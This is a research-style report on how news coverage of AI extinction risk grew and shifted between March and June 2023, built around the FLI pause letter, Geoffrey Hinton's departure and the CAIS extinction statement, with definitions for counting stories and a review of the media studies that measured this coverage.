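# The surge in news about existential risk from AI, March to June 2023: size, sources and decline

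## The three events of spring 2023 and the terms for measuring their coverage

Between March and June 2023, three events moved the idea that artificial intelligence could end humanity from specialist debate into general news. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. On 1 May Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose research underlies much of modern AI, announced that he had left Google and wanted to talk about the technology's dangers. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI, signed by the heads of several leading AI companies. In this report, "the surge" means the rise in news stories about the risk of human extinction from AI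 during these months.

AI was already a leading news subject before these events. On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that holds written conversations, and let people use it for free. OpenAI (2022) introduced it as a model that could answer follow-up questions and admit its mistakes. Rival companies quickly released similar products, and on 14 March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a more capable model. The surge in news about existential risk therefore began during a wider boom in AI news. Some of the growth in talk of extinction may have come from that boom alone, since more articles about AI meant more chances to mention the worst case.

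### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is dated 22 March 2023, but the press reported it on 29 March. Kahn (2023), *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, was on Fortune's website before seven that morning, New York time, and Reuters' *Elon Musk and others urge AI pause, citing 'risks to society'* (2023) came out the same day. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) partly explains the gap. The institute had embargoed the letter until an agreed time, but someone shared it on social media too soon. The institute did not give the date of the leak. For measuring coverage, 29 March is the better starting point, because counting from 22 March would credit the letter with a week of AI news that mostly had nothing to do with it.

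The institute called on all AI laboratories to stop training any system more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Training means building a model by running huge quantities of data through it, and the institute later suggested the amount of computation used in training as a rough measure of a model's power. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not act quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit.

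The word "extinction" does not occur in the letter. The closest it comes is a series of four questions, which move from propaganda and lost jobs to nonhuman minds that might outnumber and replace people, and end with "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" A footnote cites twelve works as evidence of profound risks from AI, three of which have "existential risk" or "x-risk" in the title. Even in those works, the meaning of existential risk was disputed. Reuters reported on 31 March, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that Shiri Dori-Hacohen, who co-wrote one of the three, objected to how the institute had used her work. She had argued that AI already in use could affect decisions about climate change and nuclear war without being as intelligent as people. A journalist could fairly summarise the letter as a warning about misinformation, jobs or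 the end of civilisation, and Kahn included all three in one story.

Staff at the institute wrote the text after consulting AI experts, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the field in Montreal, and Stuart Russell, a professor at Berkeley. The best-known signatories were Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Bengio also signed. *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023), from Mila, the research institute he founded, dates his signature to 29 March.

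On that day Reuters gave the number of signatories as more than 1,000 and Kahn as more than 1,100. By Friday 31 March Reuters reported more than 1,800, and the total on the institute's website later passed 30,000. Members of the public could add their names through the website, so the last figure is not a count of experts. The institute also conceded that, before it improved its checks, some people had maliciously added the names of others who never signed.

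### Hinton's departure

Hinton's departure from Google produced an interview and a tweet, but no document or signatories. The New York Times published the interview on Monday 1 May 2023. In it Hinton, then 75, talked about leaving the company, where he had worked since 2013, when it bought his start-up for $44 million. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for research on neural networks, the mathematical models behind ChatGPT and its rivals. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) quoted the tweet, in which he denied having left to criticise Google. He wrote that he had left so that he could discuss the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", and added that the company had acted very responsibly.

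Prakash (2023), in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*, reported Hinton's fear that fake images and text would leave ordinary people unable to tell what was true, his worry about jobs, and his doubt that anyone could keep the tools from "bad actors". He had not signed the pause letter, but he thought companies should hold off scaling up their systems until they understood whether they could control them. The remark closest to the theme of extinction appeared in DW, where Hinton said he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer thought so.

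Neither Prakash nor DW reports him saying that AI could wipe out humanity. DW does credit him with the phrase "profound risks to society and humanity", but this appears to be a mistake, because the phrase comes from the first sentence of the pause letter. The mistake is small, but it would mislead a researcher coding articles by what each speaker said.

### The extinction statement

The third event, a 22-word statement published by the Center for AI Safety on 30 May 2023, put the word "extinction" into headlines. It reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The statement gives no probability or date, does not explain how extinction would come about, and makes no demand of any company. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) describes its preamble as more than twice as long. According to the preamble, people found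 it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and the center wanted to make that easier and to show how many experts shared the concern.

The heading of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) describes the risk as "on Scale with Nuclear War". This goes a little further than the sentence below it, in which the signatories agreed only that AI risk and nuclear war belonged on the same list of priorities.

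Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic led the list of signatories to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. Mustafa Suleyman, then head of Inflection AI, and Emad Mostaque of Stability AI also signed. Mostaque and Bengio signed both the statement and the earlier pause letter, while Hinton signed only the statement. Executives from Microsoft and Google signed the statement too, but no leader of Meta had done so when the press release went out. Fortune (2023) pointed out that many of the leading signatories had not signed the pause letter, which Altman had faulted for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause". The one-sentence statement did not call for anyone to stop anything, which probably made it easier for the heads of AI companies to sign.

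On the day of release, Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 350 signatories in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. A week later, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* still gave the number as "hundreds", from more than two dozen countries. The center's list gives names and positions but no total, unlike the pause letter with its running counter. But the center's staff confirmed each signatory by email or personal contact, so the figure of 350 is more reliable than the pause letter's 30,000.

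### Other events in the same weeks

Other events also prompted such stories. On 29 March, the day the press reported the pause letter, Time published an article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has long argued that advanced AI could kill everyone. He thought the letter asked for too little and wanted an indefinite halt. Altman testified before a US Senate hearing on AI on 16 May (Los Angeles Times, *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology*, 2023), and in early June a British government adviser's remarks about the dangers of AI prompted more stories.

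Government reactions also make news. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, shared the extinction statement on Twitter and wrote that his government was "looking very carefully at this", according to the center's newsletter. Because coverage of these events overlaps, a daily or weekly count can establish only so much. Yudkowsky's article and the first reports of the pause letter appeared on the same day, so separating their coverage requires reading the stories. In early June, a weekly count would mix the adviser's remarks with late coverage of the statement.

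### Terms for counting stories

Several researchers and organisations have measured parts of this coverage, but no published study appears to count the stories week by week from March to June. The partial counts are based on different rules, so comparing them requires a fixed set of terms.

An existential-risk story is a news item containing the claim that AI could cause human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe, whether the writer endorses, reports or disputes that claim. Goudarzi's article qualifies, although she places the fear among "science fictionish possibilities" and suggests that the loudest voices may not be the clearest ones. A high count is therefore a sign of attention to the claim, but is not by itself evidence of agreement with it. Prakash's article on Hinton covers one of the three events but does not qualify, because it never mentions extinction.

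Volume is the number of existential-risk stories published in a given period. If a group of newspapers prints 40 of them in a week, the volume for that week is 40. The total depends on how republished stories are counted. For example, the first Reuters report on the pause letter also ran on Kitco, a site best known for news about gold prices. That is one story when counting texts but two when counting publications, or dozens if many outlets took the same wire copy.

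Volume also climbs when newspapers write more about AI. Share corrects for that by dividing the number of existential-risk stories by the number of all AI stories in the same outlets and period. If those newspapers print 800 AI stories in the week with 40 existential-risk stories, the share is 5 percent. If the next week brings 80 existential-risk stories among 1,600 on AI, volume has doubled and share has not changed. Volume is useful for estimating how often people met the claim, and share for judging whether it took up more of the conversation about AI.

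The baseline is the usual level of coverage before the surge. Claims about how much coverage grew, or whether it returned to normal, depend on it. If the peak week brought 60 stories, coverage grew twelvefold against a baseline of 5 a week but sixfold against a baseline of 10. The excess coverage, which is the number of stories above the baseline, changes much less, from 55 to 50. Choosing a baseline for 2023 is difficult because ChatGPT had already changed AI news by December 2022. Baselines from the autumn of 2022 and from February 2023 therefore reflect different normal levels of coverage, and a measurement is hard to interpret unless the researchers state which one they used.

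Prominence is how visibly an outlet places a story. A report of the extinction statement adds one to the volume whether it runs on the front page or page 20, but far more people will see it on the front page. Most databases of news text record the words and the date but omit the position or record it inconsistently, so high volume with low prominence can be mistaken for saturation.

Whichever of these terms applies, a story may be about extinction or only mention it. Goudarzi's article is about extinction, since its news is the extinction statement. Kahn's report is about a proposed moratorium and who signed it, and only mentions extinction. One sentence concerns a possible "grave risk to all human civilization", and near the end Kahn paraphrases Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, who denied that the real danger was AI destroying the human race. That paraphrase is the plainest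 reference to extinction in the report, but it was added in an update later the same day, so an archived copy of the first version would not include it.

Keyword searches handle such cases badly. A search for "extinction" returns Goudarzi's article but not Kahn's. A search for "humanity" returns both, but also Prakash's, because she quotes Google's chief executive calling AI "the most profound technology humanity is working on". "Existential" appears in the Reuters report on the disputed citations, where it describes climate change and nuclear war.

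The more serious reason for counting the two kinds separately is that their numbers probably change differently over time. Journalists reuse background paragraphs. Prakash and DW both mentioned the March letter when they covered Hinton, and Goudarzi and the Los Angeles Times mentioned it when they covered the statement. Once a warning about the end of humanity has become background, journalists can repeat it in articles on company earnings or school essays for as long as AI remains in the news, but they need a new event to write a story about extinction itself. A single total could therefore stay high after editors had stopped commissioning articles on extinction, or rise in a month when nothing new had happened. A coder can usually tell which kind a story is by asking what would remain if an editor cut every sentence on the end of humanity. Kahn's article would still be a news report about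 a moratorium, while almost nothing of Goudarzi's would remain.

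## How much existential-risk coverage grew

Growth in the volume of existential-risk stories can come from growth in AI news or from a higher share, and the two combine by multiplication:

volume of existential-risk stories = volume of AI stories × share

The equation follows from the definition of share. It separates growth due to the wider boom in AI news from growth due to more frequent talk of extinction.

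Suppose, with invented figures, that a group of outlets publishes 2,000 AI stories in one month and 2 percent of them, or 40, mention human extinction. A few months later, the same outlets publish 12,000 AI stories in a month, and 5 percent, or 600, mention it. Existential-risk stories have grown 15-fold because AI stories grew sixfold and the share mentioning extinction grew 2.5-fold (6 × 2.5 = 15).

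How many of the 560 extra stories came from each cause depends on which change is counted first. If AI news grows first, at the old share of 2 percent, it adds 200 stories, taking the count from 40 to 240, and the higher share adds the other 360. If the share rises first, the count goes from 40 to 100, and the growth in AI news adds the other 500. Logarithms give the same split in either order, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors. The count grew 15-fold, and the natural logarithm of 15 (about 2.71) is the logarithm of 6 for the growth in AI news (1.79) plus the logarithm of 2.5 for the higher share (0.92). On this scale the growth in AI news accounts for 1.79 out of 2.71, or about two thirds of the increase.

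No one appears to have published month-by-month figures for the surge that show, for the same outlets, both the number of AI stories and the share that concerned extinction. Several research groups counted AI stories, but fewer tried to measure how many concerned extinction, and those that did used periods too long or samples too small to isolate the spring of 2023.

### How fast AI news grew

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) is the most detailed study of the period. The researchers wanted to know what readers of free news websites had seen, so they took the 25 most visited English-language news sites and dropped those that require a subscription, including the New York Times and the Washington Post. The remaining 18 sites were eight American, five British and five Indian, among them the BBC, CNN, Fox News, the Daily Mail and the Times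 of India. They used Google to search each site for articles from 31 May 2022 to 31 May 2023 using the terms "AI", "ChatGPT" and "machine learning".

The searches returned 15,539 articles. The researchers removed 4,827 duplicates or near-duplicates, 132 articles in other languages and 4,525 that never mentioned AI in the body of the text. They also removed 209 that mentioned ChatGPT but not AI, which left 5,846. Because they removed duplicates, the total is closer to a count of distinct articles than of the times those articles were published.

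The researchers split the year at 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The 18 sites together published an average of 132 articles a month on AI in the six months before the launch and 842 in the six months after. In the body of the article, the researchers report a rise of more than six times, which matches these averages (842 divided by 132 is 6.4), but in the abstract they write that media attention rose tenfold. The lower figure is safer, because the monthly averages add up to 5,844 articles over the year, almost exactly the 5,846 in the collection, and "tenfold" overstates the average rise by more than half.

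Even the lower figure may be somewhat too high. Ryazanov and colleagues mention signs that Google gives more weight to recent pages. They were still collecting data in June 2023, when articles from the summer of 2022 were about a year old, and any old articles that Google failed to return would make the growth look steeper. They could not establish whether this affected their sample. Growth also varied widely between outlets. Only about 1 percent of the Fox News articles in the collection, and 3.5 percent of those from MSN, date from the first six months. Coverage grew about tenfold on the five Indian sites and tripled on BuzzFeed. Fox News probably did not publish a hundred times as much about AI after November 2022 as before, and missing older pages might explain part of that gap.

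The dates are a more serious limitation for studying the surge. The period after the launch of ChatGPT lasts about 183 days, and 119 of them fall before 29 March, when the press first reported the pause letter. The collection ends on 31 May, one day after the extinction statement. The average of 842 combines four months of news about chatbots, school essays and Microsoft with two months that contain all three events, and it leaves out nearly all the coverage that followed the extinction statement. The design is sensible for a study of ChatGPT, but it cannot isolate the effect of the spring events. The researchers also do not claim to have established causes, even for ChatGPT.

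A monthly count exists for Britain. Jasper Roe and Mike Perkins searched a database of British news for headlines about AI or chatbots, from 1 January to 30 May 2023. Roe and Perkins (2023), in *'What they're not telling you about ChatGPT'*, collected 671 headlines, with the following monthly totals:

| Month in 2023 | Headlines |
|---|---|
| January | 38 |
| February | 133 |
| March | 127 |
| April | 178 |
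| May (to the 30th) | 195 |

Roe and Perkins report a fivefold increase from January to May in their results but a threefold increase in their conclusion. The table supports the fivefold figure (195 divided by 38 is 5.1).

The largest jump, from 38 headlines in January to 133 in February, came before any of the three events. From February to May the total grew by a factor of about 1.5. On a logarithmic scale, roughly three quarters of the growth between January and May had happened by February.

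A count of online articles about ChatGPT from the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, and Media Cloud, an archive of online news, also shows coverage growing. The Columbia Journalism Review reported that online news sites began covering ChatGPT in earnest only about two months after its release. According to The Decoder, a German site that covers AI, Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI raised the usual level of attention at the end of January. Attention reached a temporary peak in early February, when Microsoft announced that it would build ChatGPT into its search engine Bing. It then stayed at more than twice its late-January level, with a further spike around a hearing in Congress.

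The two counts cover different things, British headlines on AI and online articles on ChatGPT, but both jump around the beginning of February. Growth in AI news therefore looks enormous when measured from January 2023 or autumn 2022, but modest when measured from February. The growth since those earlier dates would have multiplied existential-risk stories even if their share of AI news had never changed. If AI stories in general grew only about 1.5 times between February and May, as the British headlines suggest, then any large rise in existential-risk stories over those months must have come mainly from a higher share.

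Roe and Perkins were probably too confident that attention had not begun to decline by the end of their study period. They cite the fact that six of the seven news brands had their highest total in May, but their own monthly figures do not quite support this. The Times fell from 33 headlines in April to 27 in May, and the smaller outlets grouped as "other" fell from 31 to 26. The Independent rose from 38 to 52, and without it the combined total would have barely changed between the two months. Monthly totals also cannot identify the day or week on which coverage peaked.

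### Whether danger took a larger share

Ryazanov and colleagues used semantic frames to find out what the articles were about. A semantic frame is a template for a type of situation, with a slot for each role. One of their examples is the question "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?" The word "warning" indicates the frame for warning, "artists" fills the speaker slot, and the use of AI-generated images fills the topic slot. A program trained on FrameNet, a database of such frames built by linguists, can label them automatically.

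A frame can cover more wordings than a keyword search. A search for "risk" would miss a sentence about harm, but both words can evoke the same frame. The disadvantage is that a frame can also include warnings about AI that aren't about existential risk, such as the example about artists, which concerns pictures.

The researchers ran the labelling program on the 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI, producing about 420,000 frame labels. They then chose by hand the danger-related frames from those that occurred at least 100 times. Their list includes "Warning", "Risky situation", "Catastrophe" and "Weapon", but also "Theft" and "Arrest". The share of articles containing at least one danger-related frame rose from 37.7 percent before the launch of ChatGPT to 44.8 percent afterwards.

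By the equation from the beginning of the section, these results imply that most of the growth in articles with some language of danger came from the growth in AI news. At 132 articles a month, 37.7 percent is about 50 articles, and at 842 a month, 44.8 percent is about 377. That is about a 7.6-fold increase, the product of a 6.4-fold increase in AI news and a 1.2-fold increase in the share with such language. On a logarithmic scale, the growth in AI news accounts for more than nine tenths of the increase.

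Warnings grew much faster than frames overall. The program found the "Warning" frame 37 times before the launch and 845 times after it, and its share of all frames tripled. The share of the "Risky situation" frame, which covers mentions of something dangerous whether or not the writer names who is in danger, rose to 1.87 times its earlier level. The share of "Being at risk", in which the writer does name the person or thing in danger, rose to 1.39 times its earlier level. Total frames grew 7.6-fold, which accounts for about two thirds of the growth in warnings on a logarithmic scale.

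The paper's appendix gives counts for three frames closer to the idea of extinction, and their shares of all frames changed little. Occurrences of "Catastrophe" rose from 65 to 442, slightly less than the growth in frames overall, so its share fell a little. "Killing" and "Destroying" gained some share, but neither change was statistically significant. These words are an imperfect measure, since an article can discuss human extinction without them or use them about something else, such as a car accident. Still, if extinction had become a standard part of AI news by the end of May, one might have expected at least "Catastrophe" to gain share. It is unclear from these counts whether the increase in warnings was mostly about other things or the two months of the surge were too small a part of the period to change the average.

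A sentence about AI can contain a danger-related frame without presenting AI as the danger, for example if it describes software that detects fraud. Two of the researchers therefore read 400 randomly chosen sentences with such frames, half from before the launch and half from after. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35 percent of the earlier sentences and 64 percent of the later ones, and the other in 31 and 67.5 percent. They agreed on more than three quarters of the sentences, which is decent for this sort of judgement.

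The share of very broad or unspecified threats from AI, which might include threats to humanity, about doubled, from 13 to 28 percent by one coder's reading and from 16 to 30.5 percent by the other's. Most talk of extinction would probably fall into this category, along with vague references to "the dangers of AI". Specific threats such as fraud or abuse would go in other categories, and the researchers attribute much of the general shift to threats of that kind. The doubling could therefore equally reflect a large rise in existential-risk stories or a large rise in vague references to danger.

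The researchers also counted articles that mentioned artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as people can. Most arguments that AI could cause extinction concern systems at or beyond that level. The number of articles mentioning AGI rose from 15 before the launch to 100 afterwards, but their share of AI coverage stayed at about 1.9 percent because the total grew at the same rate. Ryazanov and colleagues call this somewhat unexpected, and suggest that proportional growth alone could have made such ideas more visible to the public. Readers of general news would have seen AGI mentioned almost seven times as often, while people who read only AI news would have seen it in the same share of articles.

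The share of alarming stories might also have risen somewhat without any of the three events. In the Columbia Journalism Review, Felix Simon, a researcher who studies AI in the news, wrote that coverage of a new technology usually begins with promises, splits into predictions of utopia and apocalypse, and settles into more careful reporting after a few months. If he is right, the apocalyptic stage was due at about the spring of 2023, and comparing the months before and after the pause letter would overstate the letter's effect.

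### Counts of the extinction claim itself

Only a few researchers counted stories about existential risk specifically. The clearest figure for its share comes from Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They collected 42,853 English-language articles on AI, published by news sites in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to list the negative effects of AI that each article mentioned. Of the 16,312 articles found to mention such effects, 7.24 percent mentioned existential risks, a category that includes human extinction, loss of control over AI and systems that act against human interests.

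The 7.24 percent is a share of the 16,312 articles that mention some harm. It comes to about 1,180 articles, so existential risk's share of all the AI articles in the collection is 2.8 percent. That figure is an average over almost three years, and Allaham and colleagues do not break it down by date, so it does not show whether the share was higher in the spring of 2023 or in which months it was lower.

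The researchers kept only the categories in which GPT-4o found at least 70 percent of the cases that human coders had identified. In some of these, more than a third of GPT-4o's labels did not match the coders'. The existential-risk category is also a little wider than the definition of an existential-risk story, since it includes wars and cyber conflicts that might not be permanent catastrophes.

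The share also depends on which AI stories are in the denominator, so two researchers who agree on which stories concern extinction could still report shares that differ by a factor of two. *Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies* (2024) reports that 17,590 of 91,930 articles, or 19.1 percent, mention negative effects of AI. In Allaham and colleagues' collection, the equivalent figure is 38 percent. The keywords behind the 19.1 percent figure included "virtual reality", "weapons system" and "driverless car", and such a broad list brings in many articles that have little to do with the debate over AI and its risks.

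On 8 June 2023, Brigitte Nerlich searched the news database Nexis for items containing "existential risk" together with "AI" or "artificial intelligence" (Nerlich, 2023, *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*). She found more than 2,000 in English-language news since 2005 and about 200 in British newspapers. The earliest British item was a Daily Telegraph piece from October 2007 about a television series on the future.

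Nerlich's search is most useful as evidence of coverage before the surge. The British press covered the subject long before ChatGPT, with articles appearing when a centre for the study of existential risk opened in Cambridge in 2012, when Stephen Hawking and others warned about intelligent machines in 2014, and when Elon Musk called AI a fundamental existential risk in 2017. In the worldwide results, she noticed a clear increase from around 2017. She writes that the discussion exploded in 2023 but gives no count for that year, so her search can't be used to calculate a growth rate.

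Her count is probably too low because it includes only stories with the exact phrase "existential risk". It would miss a story about an "existential threat", or a short report that quoted only the extinction statement or only the main text of the pause letter, since neither contains the phrase. If journalists began to write "extinction" instead of "existential risk", that would have lowered the count even as the subject became more common.

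Two scholars writing in The Conversation counted articles over a longer period, from 1980 to 2023. They gathered every article from the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal and the Washington Post that contained "apocalypse" or "apocalyptic", and removed those about religion or entertainment. That left 9,380 articles that mentioned at least one of four threats: nuclear war, disease, climate change and AI. Almost none mentioned AI until 2015. In 2023, for the first time, more mentioned AI than nuclear war.

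This result fills a gap, because Ryazanov and colleagues had to leave out two of the three newspapers. It is a milestone for AI, but it is a ranking and doesn't measure how fast coverage grew. Nuclear war was also easier to overtake by then. It had dominated during the Cold War, but climate change and disease had both overtaken it by the 1990s. The word "apocalypse" is also used loosely. An article on feared office job losses could easily contain it, and an article on climate that mentioned AI in passing might count towards both topics. The comparison covers whole years, so the 2023 total includes the months before the pause letter and the second half of the year as well as the surge.

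Swedish opinion pages give a quite different impression. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, searched a Swedish press archive for opinion pieces on AI from 2000 to 25 October 2023. They found 318 and kept 74 after excluding those that mentioned AI only in passing. Three academics sorted the 74 by the main type of risk discussed. Thirty-one focused on short-term risks, meaning concrete problems such as bias or lost jobs, and 11 on long-term risks, which the researchers defined as hypothetical scenarios or existential threats to humanity. The other 32 did not focus on risk.

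Opinion pieces increased sharply from January 2023, but most of the increase was in pieces on short-term risk, and those on long-term risk increased only modestly. This is the only one of these counts that clearly extends past the surge, since it covers the summer and most of October and records when each piece appeared. It also separates pieces about extinction from those that only mention it. By that stricter standard, Sweden had little sign of a surge, although the national media sometimes consult Max Tegmark, the Swede who heads the Future of Life Institute, as an expert.

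There were only 11 pieces, and one mathematician wrote four of them, so a single person can move the trend. One of the examples the researchers give, which accuses AI companies of playing Russian roulette, dates from 18 February 2023, before the pause letter. Opinion pages might also hide a surge, because an editor can run a wire report about the extinction statement within minutes, while an opinion piece on extinction needs an author who is ready to defend a position. A modest rise in Swedish opinion pieces is therefore compatible with a large rise in Swedish news stories, which Bruinsma and colleagues did not count.

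The ratios in the table are for AI news or the language of danger. None of the counts of existential-risk coverage supports a ratio for spring 2023.

| Source | What the researchers counted | Dates | Growth found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryazanov and colleagues | AI articles on 18 free news sites | 31 May 2022 to 31 May 2023, split at 30 November | 132 to 842 a month, about 6.4 times |
| Ryazanov and colleagues | Articles with a danger-related frame | Same | 37.7% to 44.8% of AI articles |
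| Ryazanov and colleagues | "Warning" frames in sentences on AI | Same | Share of all frames up about 3 times |
| Ryazanov and colleagues | Articles that mention AGI | Same | 15 to 100, with the share flat at about 1.9% |
| Roe and Perkins | British headlines on AI | 1 January to 30 May 2023 | 38 to 195 a month, about 5 times (1.5 times from February) |
| The Decoder, on Tow Center data | Online articles on ChatGPT | Late January to spring 2023 | More than doubled by early February and stayed there |
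| Allaham and colleagues | Articles that mention existential risks from AI | January 2022 to October 2024 | No split by date; 7.24% of articles that mention a harm |
| Nerlich | Items with "existential risk" and AI | 2005 to 8 June 2023 | Increase from about 2017; no figure for 2023 |
| The Conversation | "Apocalypse" articles in three US newspapers | 1980 to 2023 | AI above nuclear war for the first time in 2023; no ratio |
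| Bruinsma and colleagues | Swedish opinion pieces on AI | 2000 to 25 October 2023 | Modest rise in long-term risk, 11 of 74 pieces |

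## What each event added and when coverage peaked

No one appears to have published a count that divides the surge among the pause letter, Hinton's departure and the extinction statement. The three events became news in different ways, so a search that finds most of the coverage of one can miss much of the coverage of another. The best evidence of what each event added is how journalists covered it, along with a few dated figures from organisers and researchers.

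### The letter and its list of names

Reporters covering the pause letter could name Elon Musk as a signatory, ask companies and politicians whether they accepted its demand, and update the signature count as it grew. The Future of Life Institute's *2023 Annual Report* (2025) puts the eventual total at over 33,000.

Because the letter made a concrete demand, official responses to it were also news. Jones (2023) lists several in *Don't Look Up!*, an issue of the institute's newsletter. Twelve members of the European Parliament called for tailored rules on large general-purpose models. The leaders of three international standards bodies cited the letter when asking companies and civil society to engage with technical standards, and US senators and expert witnesses discussed it at a hearing on AI in defence. Jones also reports "intense media coverage" and names seven outlets, from Fox to The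 Economist, but gives no number of articles. The issue is dated 31 March but covers events from April, so its date doesn't show that all this happened within two days of the first reports.

Opinion writers also took up the subject. After Time published Yudkowsky's article, it ran one by Max Tegmark, the institute's president, who compared the world's response to superintelligent AI to that of the society in the film *Don't Look Up*, which fails to deal with an approaching comet. On 15 April the Financial Times published "The dangerous race to God-like AI", which Nerlich quotes at length in her survey of the British press. It is unclear whether the letter prompted that essay, since an editor might well have wanted it after GPT-4 alone.

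Peter Doocy of Fox News also raised the subject at a White House press briefing. Karine Jean-Pierre, the press secretary, laughed and then gave a general answer. A coder would have to attribute clips and write-ups of the exchange to the letter, to Yudkowsky's article, or to both.

Many stories about the letter were probably not about existential risk. Two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked the first hundred signatories about their motives. According to MIT News, Will Knight wrote in Wired that relatively few of them were worried about a looming threat to humanity. A reporter who called a signatory for comment could easily have ended up writing about something else.

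In its annual report, the institute claims mentions in "more than 1,300 unique articles" over "the past six months alone", without saying which six months. The same passage links to an article that Le Monde published on 19 March 2024, so the period probably began no earlier than September 2023, after the surge. The figure also covers every mention of the institute, which campaigns against autonomous weapons and co-produced a film about AI in nuclear command systems. It therefore can't be used to measure coverage of the letter.

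Mainstream outlets were already covering AI risk before the letter. *The Overton Window widens*, a blog post of 23 March 2023, lists articles on the subject in the New York Times, CNBC, Time and several others. Some of the articles mentioned human extinction and called for government regulation. The press first reported the letter six days later, so the days before it are a poor baseline for news without such stories.

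### A resignation followed by a week of interviews

Coverage of Hinton began with a New York Times story on 1 May rather than a signed document, and other outlets followed by reporting what he said next. The earliest reports, such as those from Prakash and DW, included no warning from him of human extinction, but by 2 May, according to Nerlich's summary, the Independent was reporting that he had warned of the "existential risk of robotic intelligence".

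Improve the News' web page *Geoffrey Hinton* lists Hinton's claims by date. On 3 May he estimated that digital intelligence could overtake people within "5 to 20 years", on 4 May he described powerful AI systems "taking control" as an "existential threat", and on 8 May he called AI an "existential risk". The same day, Fortune's *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat* (Daniel, 2023) reported his comparison of AI with climate change. Each interview gave editors a new quotation for a headline, even at outlets that hadn't spoken to him. The Columbia Journalism Review listed one such headline, "'Godfather of AI' says AI could kill humans", among those it considered hyperbolic.

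The news of Hinton's resignation and the existential-risk stories about it appeared at different times, which complicates any count. A daily count for 1 May would include many articles about Hinton that never mention extinction, and a count that stopped on 2 May would miss most of the interviews. A search for his name would also pick up earlier articles, because he had already given CBS an interview about AI that spring. His resignation had no organiser to keep a tally, and no one seems to have published even a rough number of articles about it.

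### One sentence that rivals could sign

The signatories kept the extinction statement to 22 words because they did not necessarily agree on what the threat might look like or how to stop it, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023). Dan Hendrycks, who heads the Center for AI Safety, told the New York Times that a long menu of proposals "dilutes the message". In its press release, the center called the signatories a "historic coalition" and listed philosophers, economists, legal scholars and physicists alongside the AI experts. For reporters, the obvious news was that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, competing companies, had signed the same warning.

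Because the statement was a single sentence, journalists were likely to print it in full rather than summarise it in their own words, as they could with a long letter. Nearly every report must therefore have contained the word "extinction", and most would count as existential-risk stories under any sensible definition. The number of stories that mention the statement should be about the same as the number of existential-risk stories about it. This was not true of the pause letter or Hinton's departure.

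As with the other events, no count of articles is available. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #28* (2023), a review of the organisation's year, lists 11 outlets that covered the statement, including the New York Times, the BBC, Reuters and the Wall Street Journal. The list is evidence that coverage was broad, but it doesn't show how many articles appeared, since each outlet may have published only one. The center also chose which outlets to name, so they are not a representative sample.

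Reactions to the statement kept the story going into June. On 4 June the Independent quoted the astronomer Martin Rees as saying that AI "poses a pandemic-scale threat" but would not mean the death of humanity. The article counts as existential-risk coverage because Rees was disputing that AI could wipe out humanity, and his comparison with pandemics matches the one in the statement. On 7 June the Columbia Journalism Review published an interview with the editor of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists about AI as an "existential story".

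### Separating one event from another

A researcher could measure how much coverage each event added by counting the stories that name it, or by comparing volume before and after it and treating the difference as its effect.

Counting the articles that name an event is simple, but the total includes those that mention the event only as background. The letter's total kept rising in May because reports on Hinton and on the extinction statement often mentioned it. Over the whole period this method favours the letter, which came out two months before the statement. It also misses stories that an event prompted but that don't name it, such as a feature on whether readers should worry about AI.

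Comparing the days before and after an event picks up those features too, but the result depends on what the researcher assumes would have happened without the event. In an invented example, existential-risk stories rise by one a day in the week before an event, from 10 to 16, and average 30 a day in the week after it. A researcher who assumes a flat baseline uses the earlier week's average of 13 and credits the event with 17 extra stories a day, or 119 in the week. A researcher who assumes the rise would have continued expects an average of 20 a day and credits the event with 10 extra a day, or 70 in the week. The first estimate is 70 percent higher than the second.

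AI news was already increasing when the letter appeared. *Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges* (2023) reports 748 headlines about ChatGPT and AI in December 2022 and 2,716 in February 2023, with further growth in March. Using February as the baseline for late March therefore overstates the letter's effect.

The two methods can also disagree about a single day. *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (2024) reports an average of 14.7 Brazilian articles on AI per day. The busiest day was 13 July 2023, when Google launched its chatbot Bard in Brazil and the researchers analysed 53 articles. Counting only the articles about the launch gives 19, but subtracting the daily average from the day's total gives about 38. The other 19 or so may have been stories that the launch prompted but that were not about it, or other AI news from the same day.

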